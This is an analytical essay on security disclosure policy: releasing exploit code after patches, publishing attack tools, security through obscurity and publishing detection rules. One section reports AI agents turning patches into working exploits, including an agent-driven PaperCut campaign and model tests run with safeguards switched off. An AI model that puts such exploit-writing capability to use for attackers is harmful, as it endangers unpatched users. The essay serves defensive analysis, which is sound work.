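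This weakens the argument that publication does little harm because attackers will learn of a flaw anyway. At least some attackers already knew about each of the 18 flaws, yet many more attacks followed disclosure. But the study cannot separate the effect of releasing exploit code from that of announcing the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras found a public release date for an exploit in only four cases, each within a day of disclosure. They also counted downloads before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards. Their method misses early attacks whose files differed from those Symantec later identified, so the true increase may be smaller.

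Mitra and Ransbotham compared attacks after full disclosure with attacks after coordinated disclosure, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for LSE Business Review. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. Attacks after full disclosure spread faster and reached more firms but ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer from the earlier end that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures, since attackers abandon an attack once it stops working.

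The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, because more machines are unpatched in the first week than in the tenth. The alerts may start earlier partly because firms can recognise an attack sooner once its details are public. Mitra and Ransbotham report in the abstract of their 2015 paper that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting more flaws overall. They suggest that attackers may target these busy periods, which is worrying after a year in which monthly disclosures doubled.

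### The Kenna figures

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) is the analysis that deals most directly with exploit code. Kenna commissioned it from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and supplied most of the data. Kenna sells software that helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first, so it has a commercial interest in the report's advice to track published exploits continuously.

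Cyentia's analysts examined almost 60,000 flaws published between 2017 and 2020 and repair records from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code appeared before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch appeared first. Repairs also took longer, averaging 63 days instead of 53. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread across six times as many organisations.

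A Kenna press release for the previous volume, *Responsible Exposure?*, raised another possible explanation, that published code helps defenders notice attacks that were happening anyway. To test this, the analysts looked at the day each new detection signature came into use. If attacks had been going unnoticed, many should have shown up that day. At least one organisation did detect an attack that day for 17% of the flaws, but those detections made up less than 0.2% of all recorded activity. Signatures also tended to arrive later when the code came out before the patch.

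The analysts go too far in saying they ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days. They tested whether early code speeds up repair or detection, but not whether the two groups of flaws already differed. A flaw that gives an attacker control of a popular program attracts both researchers who write exploits and criminals who want to use it.

Differences in program popularity alone could produce a large gap in attack rates between flaws with public exploit code and flaws without it. In Kenna's data, 6.5% of flaws had public code, 3.7% had recorded attacks and 1.3% had both. So 20% of the flaws with code had recorded attacks, compared with about 2.6% of the rest. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flaws, 100 are in popular programs. Half of those 100 have public code, and attackers exploit 30% of them. Of the other 900, 2% have code and attackers exploit 1%. Within each group, flaws with and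 without code are exploited at the same rate. Overall, attackers still exploit 22% of the flaws with code and 2.6% of those without. These proportions are close to Kenna's, even though code has no effect on attacks in this example.

Kenna's data contain one sign that the seriousness of the flaws does not explain the whole 15-fold difference in activity. The difference grew to nearly 30-fold when the analysts looked only at flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely. But the programs affected by those flaws can still differ greatly in how many people use them.

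Tracking each flaw over time gives better evidence, because it compares the flaw with itself. The first volume of Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* series found that detections of attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out. But half of all exploits appeared within two weeks of the flaw's publication, when patches, news reports and new detection signatures also tend to appear. A finder with many flaws could measure the effect of releasing code more clearly by choosing at random whether to release each exploit with the patch or 60 days later, and comparing the attacks that followed.

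Dunn can decide without waiting for this experiment. Even if her code attracted no extra attackers, releasing it with the patch would do 25 units of harm, compared with 15 for never releasing it. Skilled attackers could start 20 days earlier, and the harm from that outweighs the benefit of faster patching. The multiplier affects how much harm early release does, but never makes it the better choice in this example.

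### Tools that outlast a patch

Red teams also publish general tools for carrying out attacks. Metasploit brings many exploits together in one framework, so testers don't have to write each from scratch. Mimikatz extracts login secrets from Windows computers. No single patch disables tools like these, so they stay useful much longer than a Parcel exploit, which becomes less useful as people install the patch. A 90-day delay before release therefore doesn't solve the problem.

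Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, sets out both sides of the dispute over publishing attack tools. Supporters say that publication educates defenders, gives professional testers up-to-date tools and helps train newcomers to an understaffed field. A small company's red team can use the same methods as real intruders without first spending a year writing software. Critics say that publication gives attackers free tools that they would otherwise have to pay to develop. The supporters could be right about some attackers and the critics about others.

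Suppose an attack is worth V to the attacker if defenders miss it, and nothing if they catch it. A public tool is free, but defenders catch 40% of attacks that use it because they know it well. A private tool costs 30 to write, and defenders catch only 20% of attacks that use one.

- If V is below 37.5, a private tool is not worth writing, so these attackers act only if a public tool exists.
- If V is between 37.5 and 150, the attacker would write a private tool if necessary but prefers the public one. Publication doubles the share of these attacks that defenders catch.
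- If V is above 150, the attacker writes a private tool either way.

The critics' argument is strongest for attackers below 37.5, such as a beginner who could never have broken into a school without help. The supporters' argument is strongest for the middle range, where publishing a tool leads competent criminals to use software that defenders have studied, but it fails if defenders do not study the tool. If defenders catch only 20% of attacks that use it, publication just saves attackers money.

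Litvak, who worked at the security firm Intezer, tried to find out who uses these tools. Litvak explains in *The OST map* that the team compiled open-source projects in many configurations to collect the code patterns each could produce, then searched millions of malware samples for them. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) counts 80 projects, plus 29 script-based tools that Litvak added from other firms' reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129.

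Attackers of every kind used the tools, from ransomware gangs to government groups. The least skilled attackers copied code they barely understood and often left telltale traces in it. This fits the idea that public tools help beginners but make them easier to catch. More capable criminals adapted the code, and the most sophisticated groups built it into their own software. Mimikatz was the dominant tool for moving from one machine to another inside a network.

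The example leaves out a reason for state-backed groups to use public tools. The Daily Swig reports that one such group, Turla, used Metasploit for its first entry into a network. If the attack failed, defenders found only a generic tool and could not tell who was behind it. But familiarity with public code also helped Intezer find tools belonging to another group, Lazarus, that almost no antivirus product was detecting.

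The map does not show what attackers would have done without these tools. Password-stealing tools offer one hint. They were unpopular, and Litvak thought this was because underground forums offered better ones, so withholding the public versions would probably have achieved little. Litvak had more doubts about publishing remote-control frameworks, which bundle most of what an intruder needs. Such a framework saves attackers far more work than a small program demonstrating one technique, so the case against publishing it is stronger.

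Selling attack tools only to approved customers is a compromise that had limited success in the well-known case of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for red teams. According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, the security firm Recorded Future found Cobalt Strike on 1,441 of more than 10,000 servers used to control malware in 2020. The free tool Metasploit was on 1,122. Some of those servers may have belonged to honest testers, but charging for Cobalt Strike clearly did not keep it away from criminals.

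Litvak suggests that people who publish tools deliberately make them less convenient, because attackers rarely adopted tools that took real understanding to use. They can also include odd values that defenders can search for. For example, Mimikatz by default creates login tickets that last ten years, which is highly unusual on a real network. A careful attacker will change such a value, but many who copy code without understanding it will not.

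### When a model can write the exploit

The 20 days that skilled attackers needed in Dunn's example now look very long. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of disclosed flaws, while older models and commercial scanners exploited none. Researchers have since tested how well models work from patches.

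Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, tested an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max on 100 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. They gave it the patch for each flaw and the means to run and debug the unpatched version, but no internet access. The agent reproduced 56 of the flaws on the first attempt. Each success took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average. Success meant crashing the kernel, and turning the crash into a full exploit would take more work. People had also already shown that all 100 flaws were exploitable.

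More capable models can write the full exploit. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the company's Mythos Preview model built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of a Windows machine, working from 21 kernel patches without the source code. Anthropic's public models built fewer, even with their safeguards switched off.

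Safeguards will not keep the ability to write exploits with AI from attackers for long. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download and run, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that recent downloadable models match closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

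Attackers have started to work this way. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a post for the investment firm a16z, describes a case that the security firm GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August 2026, one person set several hundred AI agents to work on PaperCut, a program that manages printers. The agents started with an empty workspace, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier, and broke into their first victim in less than four hours. The campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had found a framework built for the same purpose.

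For some flaws, the time from patch to exploit is now clearly hours rather than weeks. Even a rumour may be enough to start from, as in the OCaml case that Schneier discussed. These results don't establish a typical time, though. The PaperCut attack became known because it succeeded, and Mythos Preview failed on more than half of the patches in each of Anthropic's tests.

This makes Dunn's decision matter much less. Suppose AI lets even less skilled attackers build a Parcel exploit one day after the patch, so that harm then runs at 3 units a day without her code. Suppose the hospital and other users can also have AI agents build a test, so they patch in 25 days on average without her code. Releasing the code with the patch then results in 75 units of harm, and never releasing it results in 72. The difference used to be 60. Her code now saves attackers only a day and gives defenders nothing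 they could not make themselves. Total harm without her code, however, is nearly five times what it was.

However, defenders may not be able to use AI as freely as attackers. Many closed models refuse to write exploits, and a hospital may not allow an AI agent to attack its own network. If defenders still need Dunn's code to cut their average wait from 30 days to 25, never releasing it results in 87 units of harm and releasing it with the patch results in 75, so she should release it with the patch. Making exploits easier to write can therefore reverse the answer, but only if defenders still need her code after attackers no longer do.

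Before deciding, Dunn can check which case she is in by running several downloadable models on the patch for a day. If one of them builds a reliable exploit, attackers will gain little from hers. If they all fail, her code may save an attacker weeks of work, and she should hold it back until most users have updated. Withholding code still does the most good for patches like those that Mythos Preview failed to exploit.

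### Signs of a mistaken release

If Dunn's code appeared in real attacks soon after she published it, that would be the clearest sign that she should have kept it private. Attackers who copy code often copy its mistakes and odd values too, so a distinctive value in her exploit would help her tell copies of it from independently written exploits. If nearly all the attacks used other exploits, her release probably made little difference.

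A jump in attacks on the day the code is released, weeks after the patch and the announcement, suggests that the code caused it. If the jump came with the patch, attackers probably did not need the code.

She should also check whether defenders used the code. If nobody built it into a scanner or a detection rule, and users installed the patch at the same rate as before, the release had little benefit to offset any harm. But if testers used the code to show that the patch was incomplete, it may have prevented more attacks than it enabled. She might have achieved the same by sending the code to the vendor and a few testers first.

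## Revealing how a defended system works

Dunn found Parcel's flaw with a test file, without reading the source code. Suppose only companies that license the code can read it. The vendor could publish it, which would make the remaining flaws easier for both attackers and people like Dunn to find. A bank can similarly choose whether to describe how its mail filters work or keep their layout secret. Neither decision concerns a known flaw, so there is no patch to wait for or deadline to set.

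### A cipher and its key

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed a rule for military ciphers. As Petitcolas summarises it in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else, including the method of encryption, as public knowledge.

Keys are easy to replace. If a spy steals an army's key, the army can choose another the same day. If its security instead depended on keeping the design of its cipher machine secret, a spy who learned the design would force it to replace every machine. If each user has a different key, a thief who steals one can read only that user's messages.

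Designers can follow the rule and still keep their method secret. Petitcolas notes on a web page about the original article that they need only assume the method is public while they create it. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher quoted in a wiki article also called *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, heard from a former official that the NSA used to assume that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. Bellovin sees nothing wrong with keeping a design secret as an extra obstacle once it can survive that kind of exposure. British codebreakers, for example, had trouble with Germany's Enigma machine partly because they did not know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors.

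Once experts have attacked a cipher for decades, almost only the key needs protecting. The safety of Parcel's users, by contrast, depends on its code having no flaws, and the code almost certainly has some that nobody has found. An attacker who reads the code may need nothing else to attack it. Adding a key would not solve this, so the vendor has to find the flaws. Keeping the code secret may deter people who would help find them.

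Secrecy also works badly for programs. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asks why people can hide a key but not an algorithm, when a computer stores both as strings of bits. An encrypted message only has to stay unreadable, but a disguised program also has to run, so anyone with a copy can study what it does. DVD copy protection failed for a similar reason. Every disc had to carry the key to its own protection so that players could show the film, and somebody eventually worked out where to find it.

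### Who examines a closed system

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, by In-Uck Park and Sunoo Park, models how secrecy affects who looks for flaws. Each hacker is either good, and reports flaws so that somebody can fix them, or bad, and exploits or sells them. A hacker can examine an open system for free, examine a closed one at a cost k, or do neither. The first to find a flaw in a system wins a prize, which is larger for bad hackers because extortion and selling exploits are worth more than bug bounties and professional reputation.

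When n hackers examine the same system, the chance that hacker i finds a flaw first is

w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ))

where s is a hacker's skill and w turns skill into a weight. A hacker with a weight of 3 beats one with a weight of 1 three times in four, and a hacker who examines a system alone always wins.

The simplest version has two hackers, one open system and one closed system, and each hacker examines at most one system. A hacker chooses the closed system if the extra chance of winning there, multiplied by the prize, exceeds k. Suppose k is 3, a good hacker's prize is 2 and a bad hacker's is 10. No good hacker will examine the closed system, because even certain victory would bring a loss of 1, so anyone who breaks it must be bad.

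For example, suppose the two hackers are equally skilled and each has a 40% chance of being bad. If both always examined the open system, each would win half the time, which is worth 5 to a bad hacker. Switching to the closed system would be worth 10 − 3 = 7. But if every bad hacker switched, they would compete with each other there. In equilibrium, a bad hacker examines the closed system half the time, and both choices are worth 6.

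| | A bad hacker finds a flaw first | A good hacker finds a flaw first | Nobody examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open system | 24% | 72% | 4% |
| Closed system | 36% | 0% | 64% |

Economists call this adverse selection. The effort of examining a closed system deters the people with the least to gain, who tend to be the ones the owner would want. This happens even when some good hackers still examine the system. If k is only 0.5 and one hacker in ten is bad, 40% of those who examine the closed system are bad.

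Park and Park prove that someone who has broken a system is more likely to be bad if the system was closed, provided that a bad hacker's prize is at least 2k. The condition comes from the case where both hackers examine the open system. A bad hacker of average luck wins half the prize there, but could get the whole prize minus k by switching to the closed system. If k is more than half the prize, switching may never be worthwhile, and the closed system can go unexamined.

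### Many hackers

The main theorems allow for a random number of hackers with different skills and motivations. A hacker's prize is now the system's value multiplied by that hacker's motivation. A bad hacker is more likely than a good one to exceed any given level of motivation.

With one open and one closed system, a person who finds a flaw is still more likely to be good if the system is open. This comparison ignores systems that nobody breaks. When those are included, Park and Park show that good hackers are more likely to win the open system than the closed one if the expected number of hackers is large enough. Bad hackers are more likely to win the closed system if, in addition, very strong motivation is rarer among good hackers than among bad ones by at least a fixed proportion. With several systems of each kind, both results need this condition on motivation, and they then hold for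 any open system compared with any closed one.

A large number of hackers makes it unlikely that any system goes unexamined. If an average of five hackers choose a system, the chance that none does is below 1%. Park and Park estimate how many hackers are enough when a fifth of them are bad and the bad ones' motivation averages 2. They set k and the value of each system to 1, and give the most skilled hacker twice the weight of the least skilled. Ten hackers are enough if the good hackers' motivation averages 1, and 54 are enough if it averages 1.9. With twice the cost and a wider range of skill, the estimate of 54 rises to 4,303. These are cautious upper limits, but they show that the result depends on a real gap between the two groups' rewards.

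### Where the result can fail

With few hackers, secrecy can protect a system because nobody looks for flaws. If each of the two hackers has an 80% chance of being bad, a bad hacker finds a flaw first 72% of the time in the open system and still only 36% of the time in the closed one. In this example, the owner should prefer the closed system when each hacker's chance of being bad is above 50%, even though everyone who breaks it is bad.

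This exception holds only if each hacker has time for just one system. If hackers can examine both, they all examine the open one, and every bad hacker also pays to examine the closed one. At 80%, bad hackers then win the open system 80% of the time and the closed one 96% of the time. A hacker who can set AI agents to work on many programs at once is closer to this case.

AI may also lower k, since models can help people study programs without the source code. In the original example, where 40% of hackers are bad and each examines one system, cutting k from 3 to 0.5 raises the chance that a bad hacker breaks the closed system from 36% to 64%. Good hackers stay away until k falls below 0.2. A closed system could therefore become less safe for some time before k falls far enough to attract good hackers, who would report its flaws.

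Reading a large program takes weeks, so it is generous to assume that examining an open system takes no effort. The proofs need this assumption to hold for only some share of good hackers, however small, such as those who notice flaws by accident. If every hacker has to spend even a little effort, the argument about very large crowds fails, because competition drives all but the most motivated hackers out of both systems, and the mix of good and bad hackers can become the same in each. Park and Park expect their results to hold when the effort is small and the number of hackers is realistic, but they have not proved this.

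They also leave out what happens after discovery. A good hacker's discovery counts as a success, although attackers may use the resulting patch against people who have not installed it. In the example with the table, suppose each good discovery leads to a fraction h of the harm that a bad one does. The open system's expected harm is then 0.24 + 0.72h, against 0.36 for the closed one, so the closed system is better if h is above one-sixth. This comparison favours secrecy too much, because in 64% of cases the closed system's flaw is still there for the next hacker. Even so, a vendor who publishes code and then takes months to fix reported flaws could lose the benefit of openness.

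### Does openness help both sides equally?

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the security engineer Ross Anderson reached a different result by treating flaws as a reliability problem. Testers find the most obvious flaws early and the obscure ones much later. After t hours of testing and repair, the remaining flaws make a large program fail at a rate of about K/t, so doubling the testing time roughly halves the failure rate. K depends on the code's initial quality.

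Now suppose that closing the source code makes every flaw c times harder to find. Then t hours of testing do only as much good as t/c hours with the source, and the program would fail at a rate of cK/t if attackers could still search at full speed. But the attackers are slowed by the same factor, which brings the rate back to K/t. If c is 7, 10,000 hours of testing are equivalent to about 1,430 hours with the source. Attackers also get only a seventh as much done in an hour, so they need as long to find a flaw as they would if the source were open.

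Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, complained that people had taken this to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones in practice. He wanted to direct attention to whatever makes the two sides unequal. Park and Park's adverse selection is one example. Anderson's factors cancel only if defenders put as many hours into a closed system as into an open one. If closing the code halves the good testers' hours but doesn't reduce the attackers', the failure rate doubles.

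Another asymmetry Anderson discussed is that a vendor's own staff can test with the source code while attackers work without it, which would divide the attackers' success rate by a factor c. He thought this advantage would soon disappear, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source would do far more of the testing than a few dozen employees with it. AI could restore the advantage if a vendor can afford to run models over its private code at scale and attackers' models do much worse without that code.

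Publishing code also does not guarantee that anyone reads it. Anderson doubted that volunteers would give Linux's smartcard software as much attention as an enemy government might. Vendors may also waste the time they are given before a flaw is published. One company spent the nine months that Anderson's team gave it arguing about which department was to blame.

His most worrying case is a program with a million rare flaws, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one of them, and finds one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who has already spent a million hours has only a 0.1% chance of having found the same one.

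Publishing the code makes flaws easier for both sides to find, and in this case the effect depends on how much easier. If flaws become 100 times easier to find, the defender's million hours remove about a tenth of them, but the attacker then needs only 11 hours to find another. If they become 10,000 times easier to find, the defender removes all but about 45, and the attacker needs around 2,200 hours. Openness therefore hurts the defender until nearly all the flaws can be found. These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the defender searches first and every user installs every fix.

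### What attackers learn by trying

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) asks why soldiers hide their defences while computer security experts distrust secrecy. He compares hidden defences to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but later ones will walk around it. Secrecy works best when attackers can try only once, learn little from trying and cannot share what they learn.

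Attackers of mass-market software can usually do all three of these. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. An attacker with one copy has a one-in-twelve chance of getting through. An attacker with plenty of copies will find the safe route after six or seven tries on average, and can then post it online so that the next attacker needs only one try.

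Defenders can make old knowledge useless by changing the defence. If the safe route moves at random after every attempt, a persistent attacker needs twelve tries on average, only about twice as many as with a fixed route. But the next attacker also needs twelve, so the main benefit is that attackers gain nothing by sharing what they know. Keys and passwords work similarly, since learning one doesn't help an attacker guess the next.

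Randomness is a weak defence if an attacker can make guesses with little effort. Some programs protect sensitive data by placing it at a random address in a vast range of memory. Göktaş and colleagues (2016), in *Undermining Information Hiding (and What to Do about It)*, found such data in seconds by making the program create many hidden areas, so that a guess was much more likely to hit one. Their attacks worked on Firefox, Chrome and the database program MySQL.

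The bank's mail filters are in a better position than Parcel because they run on the bank's own machines. An attacker can test a copy of Parcel privately as many times as they like, but has to send the bank real messages to learn about its filters. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of noticing each test message, and an attacker who knows nothing about the layout needs 50 of them. The chance of escaping notice is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the bank publishes the layout and the attacker then needs only five messages, the chance rises to 77%. Keeping the layout secret therefore makes the attacker much more likely to be noticed, as long as somebody at the bank looks at the alerts.

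Swire makes an exception for surveillance, including intrusion detection systems. An intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera does not discover it, so repeated attacks do not necessarily reveal the secret.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases, shown below with examples from Parcel and the bank.

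| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: facts already in Parcel's manual | Open source: code that attackers can already take apart |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the location of the bank's decoy accounts | Information sharing: a flaw that several companies must fix before anyone announces it |

An army can tell its own side about a weakness because it knows its soldiers and can order them to fix it. Parcel's vendor more or less has to tell everyone in order to tell the defenders, since it does not know all its users and cannot give them orders. Swire, announcing the paper in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, concluded that "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships" are both often wrong.

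The weak point is the estimate of how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that this is harder to judge than Swire allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it make bad decisions, such as assuming that an attack will take weeks to work out. Swire replied that it was often hard to estimate. Defenders can see what people publish about their systems, but they have little idea how well information spreads among criminals. An owner who is unsure should therefore assume that attackers learn quickly, which favours openness about anything attackers can test in private.

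### What defenders learn from attackers

In these arguments the attacker does most of the learning, but in Pavlovic's game the defender learns too. The attacker and defender each hold a territory on a map, with borders of equal length and equal forces spread along them. The defender has to keep enough land to store something valuable. Each player can see any movement on a straight line between two points of their own territory.

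A defender who only wants to protect the border will form a circle, because a circle encloses the most land for a given length of border. The attacker can then surround the circle, see every part of it and attack wherever it is weakest. This is the familiar complaint that defenders have to guard every way in while attackers need only one.

Pavlovic's alternative is to let the attacker advance at a place the defender chooses. The defender's territory then curves around the attacker's forces, so the defender can watch them prepare each move. In computing, this is a honeypot, a decoy system that exists to be attacked. This reverses the odds, because the defender needs to recognise only one sign of the intrusion, so the attacker has to hide them all.

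In Pavlovic's account, the defender wins in the long run if there is enough land to spare and the attacker takes every bait. The second condition is very strong, because a cautious attacker would learn to suspect easy targets. The game explains which secrets are useful better than it predicts who wins. A bank loses little by publishing the design of its encryption, but if it publishes a list of its decoys, it can no longer use them to watch intruders.

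Pavlovic also challenges the assumption, behind Kerckhoffs's principle, that attackers will find any attack that exists. Real attackers have limited programming skill, so a system with a public design could still be safe if working out an attack from that design were hard enough. He suggests that defenders might aim for systems that are hard to attack in this way but easy to repair once an attack has been seen. Nobody knew how to build such systems when he wrote. AI models that write exploits weaken the idea, because they make programming skill much easier for attackers to obtain.

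### A rule for what to reveal

These arguments support publishing facts about a system that attackers can easily learn without being detected, if strangers could use those facts to find and fix flaws. An owner should keep a fact secret if attackers could learn it only by risking detection and the owner can change it after a leak. If only a few identifiable people could use the information for defence, the owner can tell them privately.

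| Fact | How attackers could learn it | Who could use it for defence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel's source code | Taking apart their own copy | Many strangers | Publish, once the vendor can keep up with reports |
| The layout of the bank's mail filters | Sending messages that the bank may notice | A few specialists | Show it to hired testers |
| The location of decoy accounts | Setting one off | The bank's own staff | Keep secret and move them regularly |
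| Keys and passwords | Theft or guessing | Only their users | Keep secret and replace after any leak |

Before keeping anything secret, the owner should consider what attackers could do if it leaked. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses includes protections that can be defeated just by knowing how they work. If the bank's filters would stop nothing once attackers knew the layout, the bank needs better filters, and secrecy only gives it time to build them. If knowing the layout would only save attackers a week of testing, keeping it secret gains the bank about a week's delay.

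A vendor that cannot publish its code can still encourage good hackers to examine it. Park and Park count promising not to sue researchers and paying for their reports as part of what makes a system open. In the example with the table, suppose the vendor raises a good hacker's prize for a flaw in the closed system from 2 to 8. Good hackers then all examine the closed system, and bad ones all choose the open one, where they no longer have to compete with good hackers. But if the open system's owner also pays 8, good hackers stay with the open system and leave the closed one to bad hackers again, so the effect depends on how much more the vendor pays than others do. Even at the original prizes, only good hackers would examine the closed system if they could do so at no cost and bad ones still had to pay. Real vendors cannot identify every good hacker, and a small group of chosen reviewers will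 miss things that others would notice, so private access is a partial substitute for publication.

Owners should also keep their security reasons separate from their commercial ones. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the two as largely independent. Parcel's vendor may have a good reason to hide its code from competitors, but that isn't evidence that hiding it protects users. The same distinction applies to AI companies, which Park and Park say have used similar arguments to justify keeping their models secret.

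An owner has probably hidden too much about its system if it usually learns about flaws from attacks rather than from reports. A lack of reports could mean that a closed system has no flaws or that well-meaning hackers are ignoring it. The owner can find out which by paying a few outsiders to examine the code for a month. If they quickly find serious flaws, there were no reports because no well-meaning hackers were looking.

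An owner has probably revealed too much if intruders avoid the decoys on their first visit or get messages past the filters on the first try. Before blaming a publication, the bank should check whether the attackers could have learned the same thing from a former employee or from another bank that uses the same filters. For published source code, the warning sign is a growing backlog of unfixed bug reports, since attackers can also read the code and may find the same flaws before the vendor fixes them.

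## Publishing a method of detection

Once users install Parcel's patch, attackers gain nothing by reading it, because knowing that the new version checks the length of every file does not help them get past the check. A detection rule leaves the flaw in place and is meant to detect attempts to exploit it. An attacker who can read the rule, or run it on their own computer, can keep altering the attack until the rule misses it. Anyone deciding whether to publish a new detection method therefore has to weigh how many more people would use it against how much less it would catch.

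### Coverage against evasion

Suppose a security team writes a rule that catches 90% of attacks of a certain kind. The team protects 1% of organisations, and attacks fall evenly on all of them. If the team keeps the rule secret, it stops 0.9% of attacks. If the team publishes it, 60% of organisations install it, and attackers adapt until it catches only 40% of attacks on those organisations. The published rule then stops 0.4 × 60% = 24% of all attacks, nearly 27 times as many as the secret one. With 60% of organisations using the published rule, secrecy would stop more attacks only if that rule caught less than 1.5% of the attacks on them.

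Secrecy is better, however, for a single platform, such as a large email provider, that already sees all the traffic the rule could protect. Coverage is 100% either way, so a secret rule stops 90% of attacks and a published one stops 40%. Many owners fall between the two cases. With the other figures unchanged, an owner should publish if it handles less than about 27% of the traffic.

Criminals send the same malware to thousands of separate organisations, and no defender sees more than a few of those organisations, so security teams publish rules for recognising it. An email provider or a card company, by contrast, runs its filter over all of its own traffic and seldom describes its current filter in full.

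Sharing a detection rule privately is a compromise between publishing it and keeping it secret. If a trusted group covers 20% of organisations and the rule still catches 80% of attacks on them, it stops 16% of all attacks, which is fewer than publishing would stop. The group would have to cover more than 30% of organisations to stop more attacks than publishing, and a group that large may well leak the rule.

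These figures count attacks on everyone. The team itself does worse by publishing, because its rule then catches 40% of attacks on its own clients instead of 90%. But suppose a hundred teams each have a rule against a different, equally common attack. Publishing its own rule lowers a team's overall protection by half a percentage point. If the other 99 publish theirs, its protection rises by almost 40 points. Each team still does slightly better by using the others' rules and keeping its own secret, but the loss from publishing is so small that a little professional credit could outweigh it.

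The 90% catch rate for a secret rule is also optimistic, because spammers can probe the email provider's filter with test messages, as attackers could probe the bank's. If the filter soon catches only 60%, a secret rule still beats a published one, but by 20 points instead of 50. The owner should therefore compare publication with what a secret rule will catch after months of use, which may be much less than on the first day.

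### What attackers have to change

How much effectiveness a detection rule loses when it is published depends on what it detects. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco ranked the signs of an attack by how hard they are for attackers to change. The table applies his ranking to an invented campaign against Parcel, starting with the easiest sign to change.

| What the rule recognises | In the Parcel campaign | What attackers must do |
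|---|---|---|
| A hash, or fingerprint, of one exact file | The file criminals sent last week | Change one bit of the file |
| A network address | The server that sent it | Move to another address |
| A domain name | The site that gives orders to the installed program | Register a new name and wait up to two days for it to spread |
| Traces on a network or computer | An oddly named folder that the program creates | Work out what gave them away and rebuild the program |
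| A tool | Any version of that program | Find or write another and learn to use it |
| Behaviour | Parcel starting a new program as it opens a file | Learn a different way to attack |

Bianco wrote after the security firm Mandiant published a long report on a hacking group. Defenders eagerly discussed the report's list of domain names, but Bianco saw much less interest in an appendix describing traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools. The domain names were easier to copy into a filter than those traces, but they were also easier for the group to replace.

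A published hash may stop working within hours, and criminals who see it learn that somebody has noticed them. By contrast, a rule that flags any Parcel file with a false length comes close to meeting Kerckhoffs's principle, because every exploit of the flaw needs a false length. Attackers can still evade the rule by encrypting the file, which hides the length, and sending the victim a password.

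### Shared rules and their gaps

Defenders have common formats for sharing detection rules. A YARA rule describes patterns of text or bytes that identify malicious files. A Sigma rule describes suspicious entries in a computer's logs, and software can translate it for many monitoring products. ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the research organisation MITRE, numbers the techniques that attackers use, so that teams can check whether their rules concern the same technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a large revision of the catalogue that added detection strategies.

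Published rules reach many organisations that would never write their own. Security vendors and firms that monitor other companies' networks use the public Sigma collection, according to *Credible Threat Detection?* (Virkud, Wang and Bates, 2026). Governments recommend it too, as in WA SOC's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, a guide from Western Australia's state security centre. The 60% coverage in the example, however, is invented.

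Many of the rules are easy to evade. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) studied rules for detecting suspicious commands on Windows computers. One rule caught a command that opened a mail server to remote connections if the attacker typed "/node:", but missed it if they typed the equivalent "-node:". Uetz (2024), presenting the work, reported that attackers could completely evade 38% of 292 Sigma rules and partly evade another 7%.

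Researchers found these evasions, so the figures do not show how often real attackers use them. Keeping a rule like this secret does not fix it, because an attacker who happens to type a hyphen gets past it without having read it. Publishing it at least let outsiders find the gap and report it.

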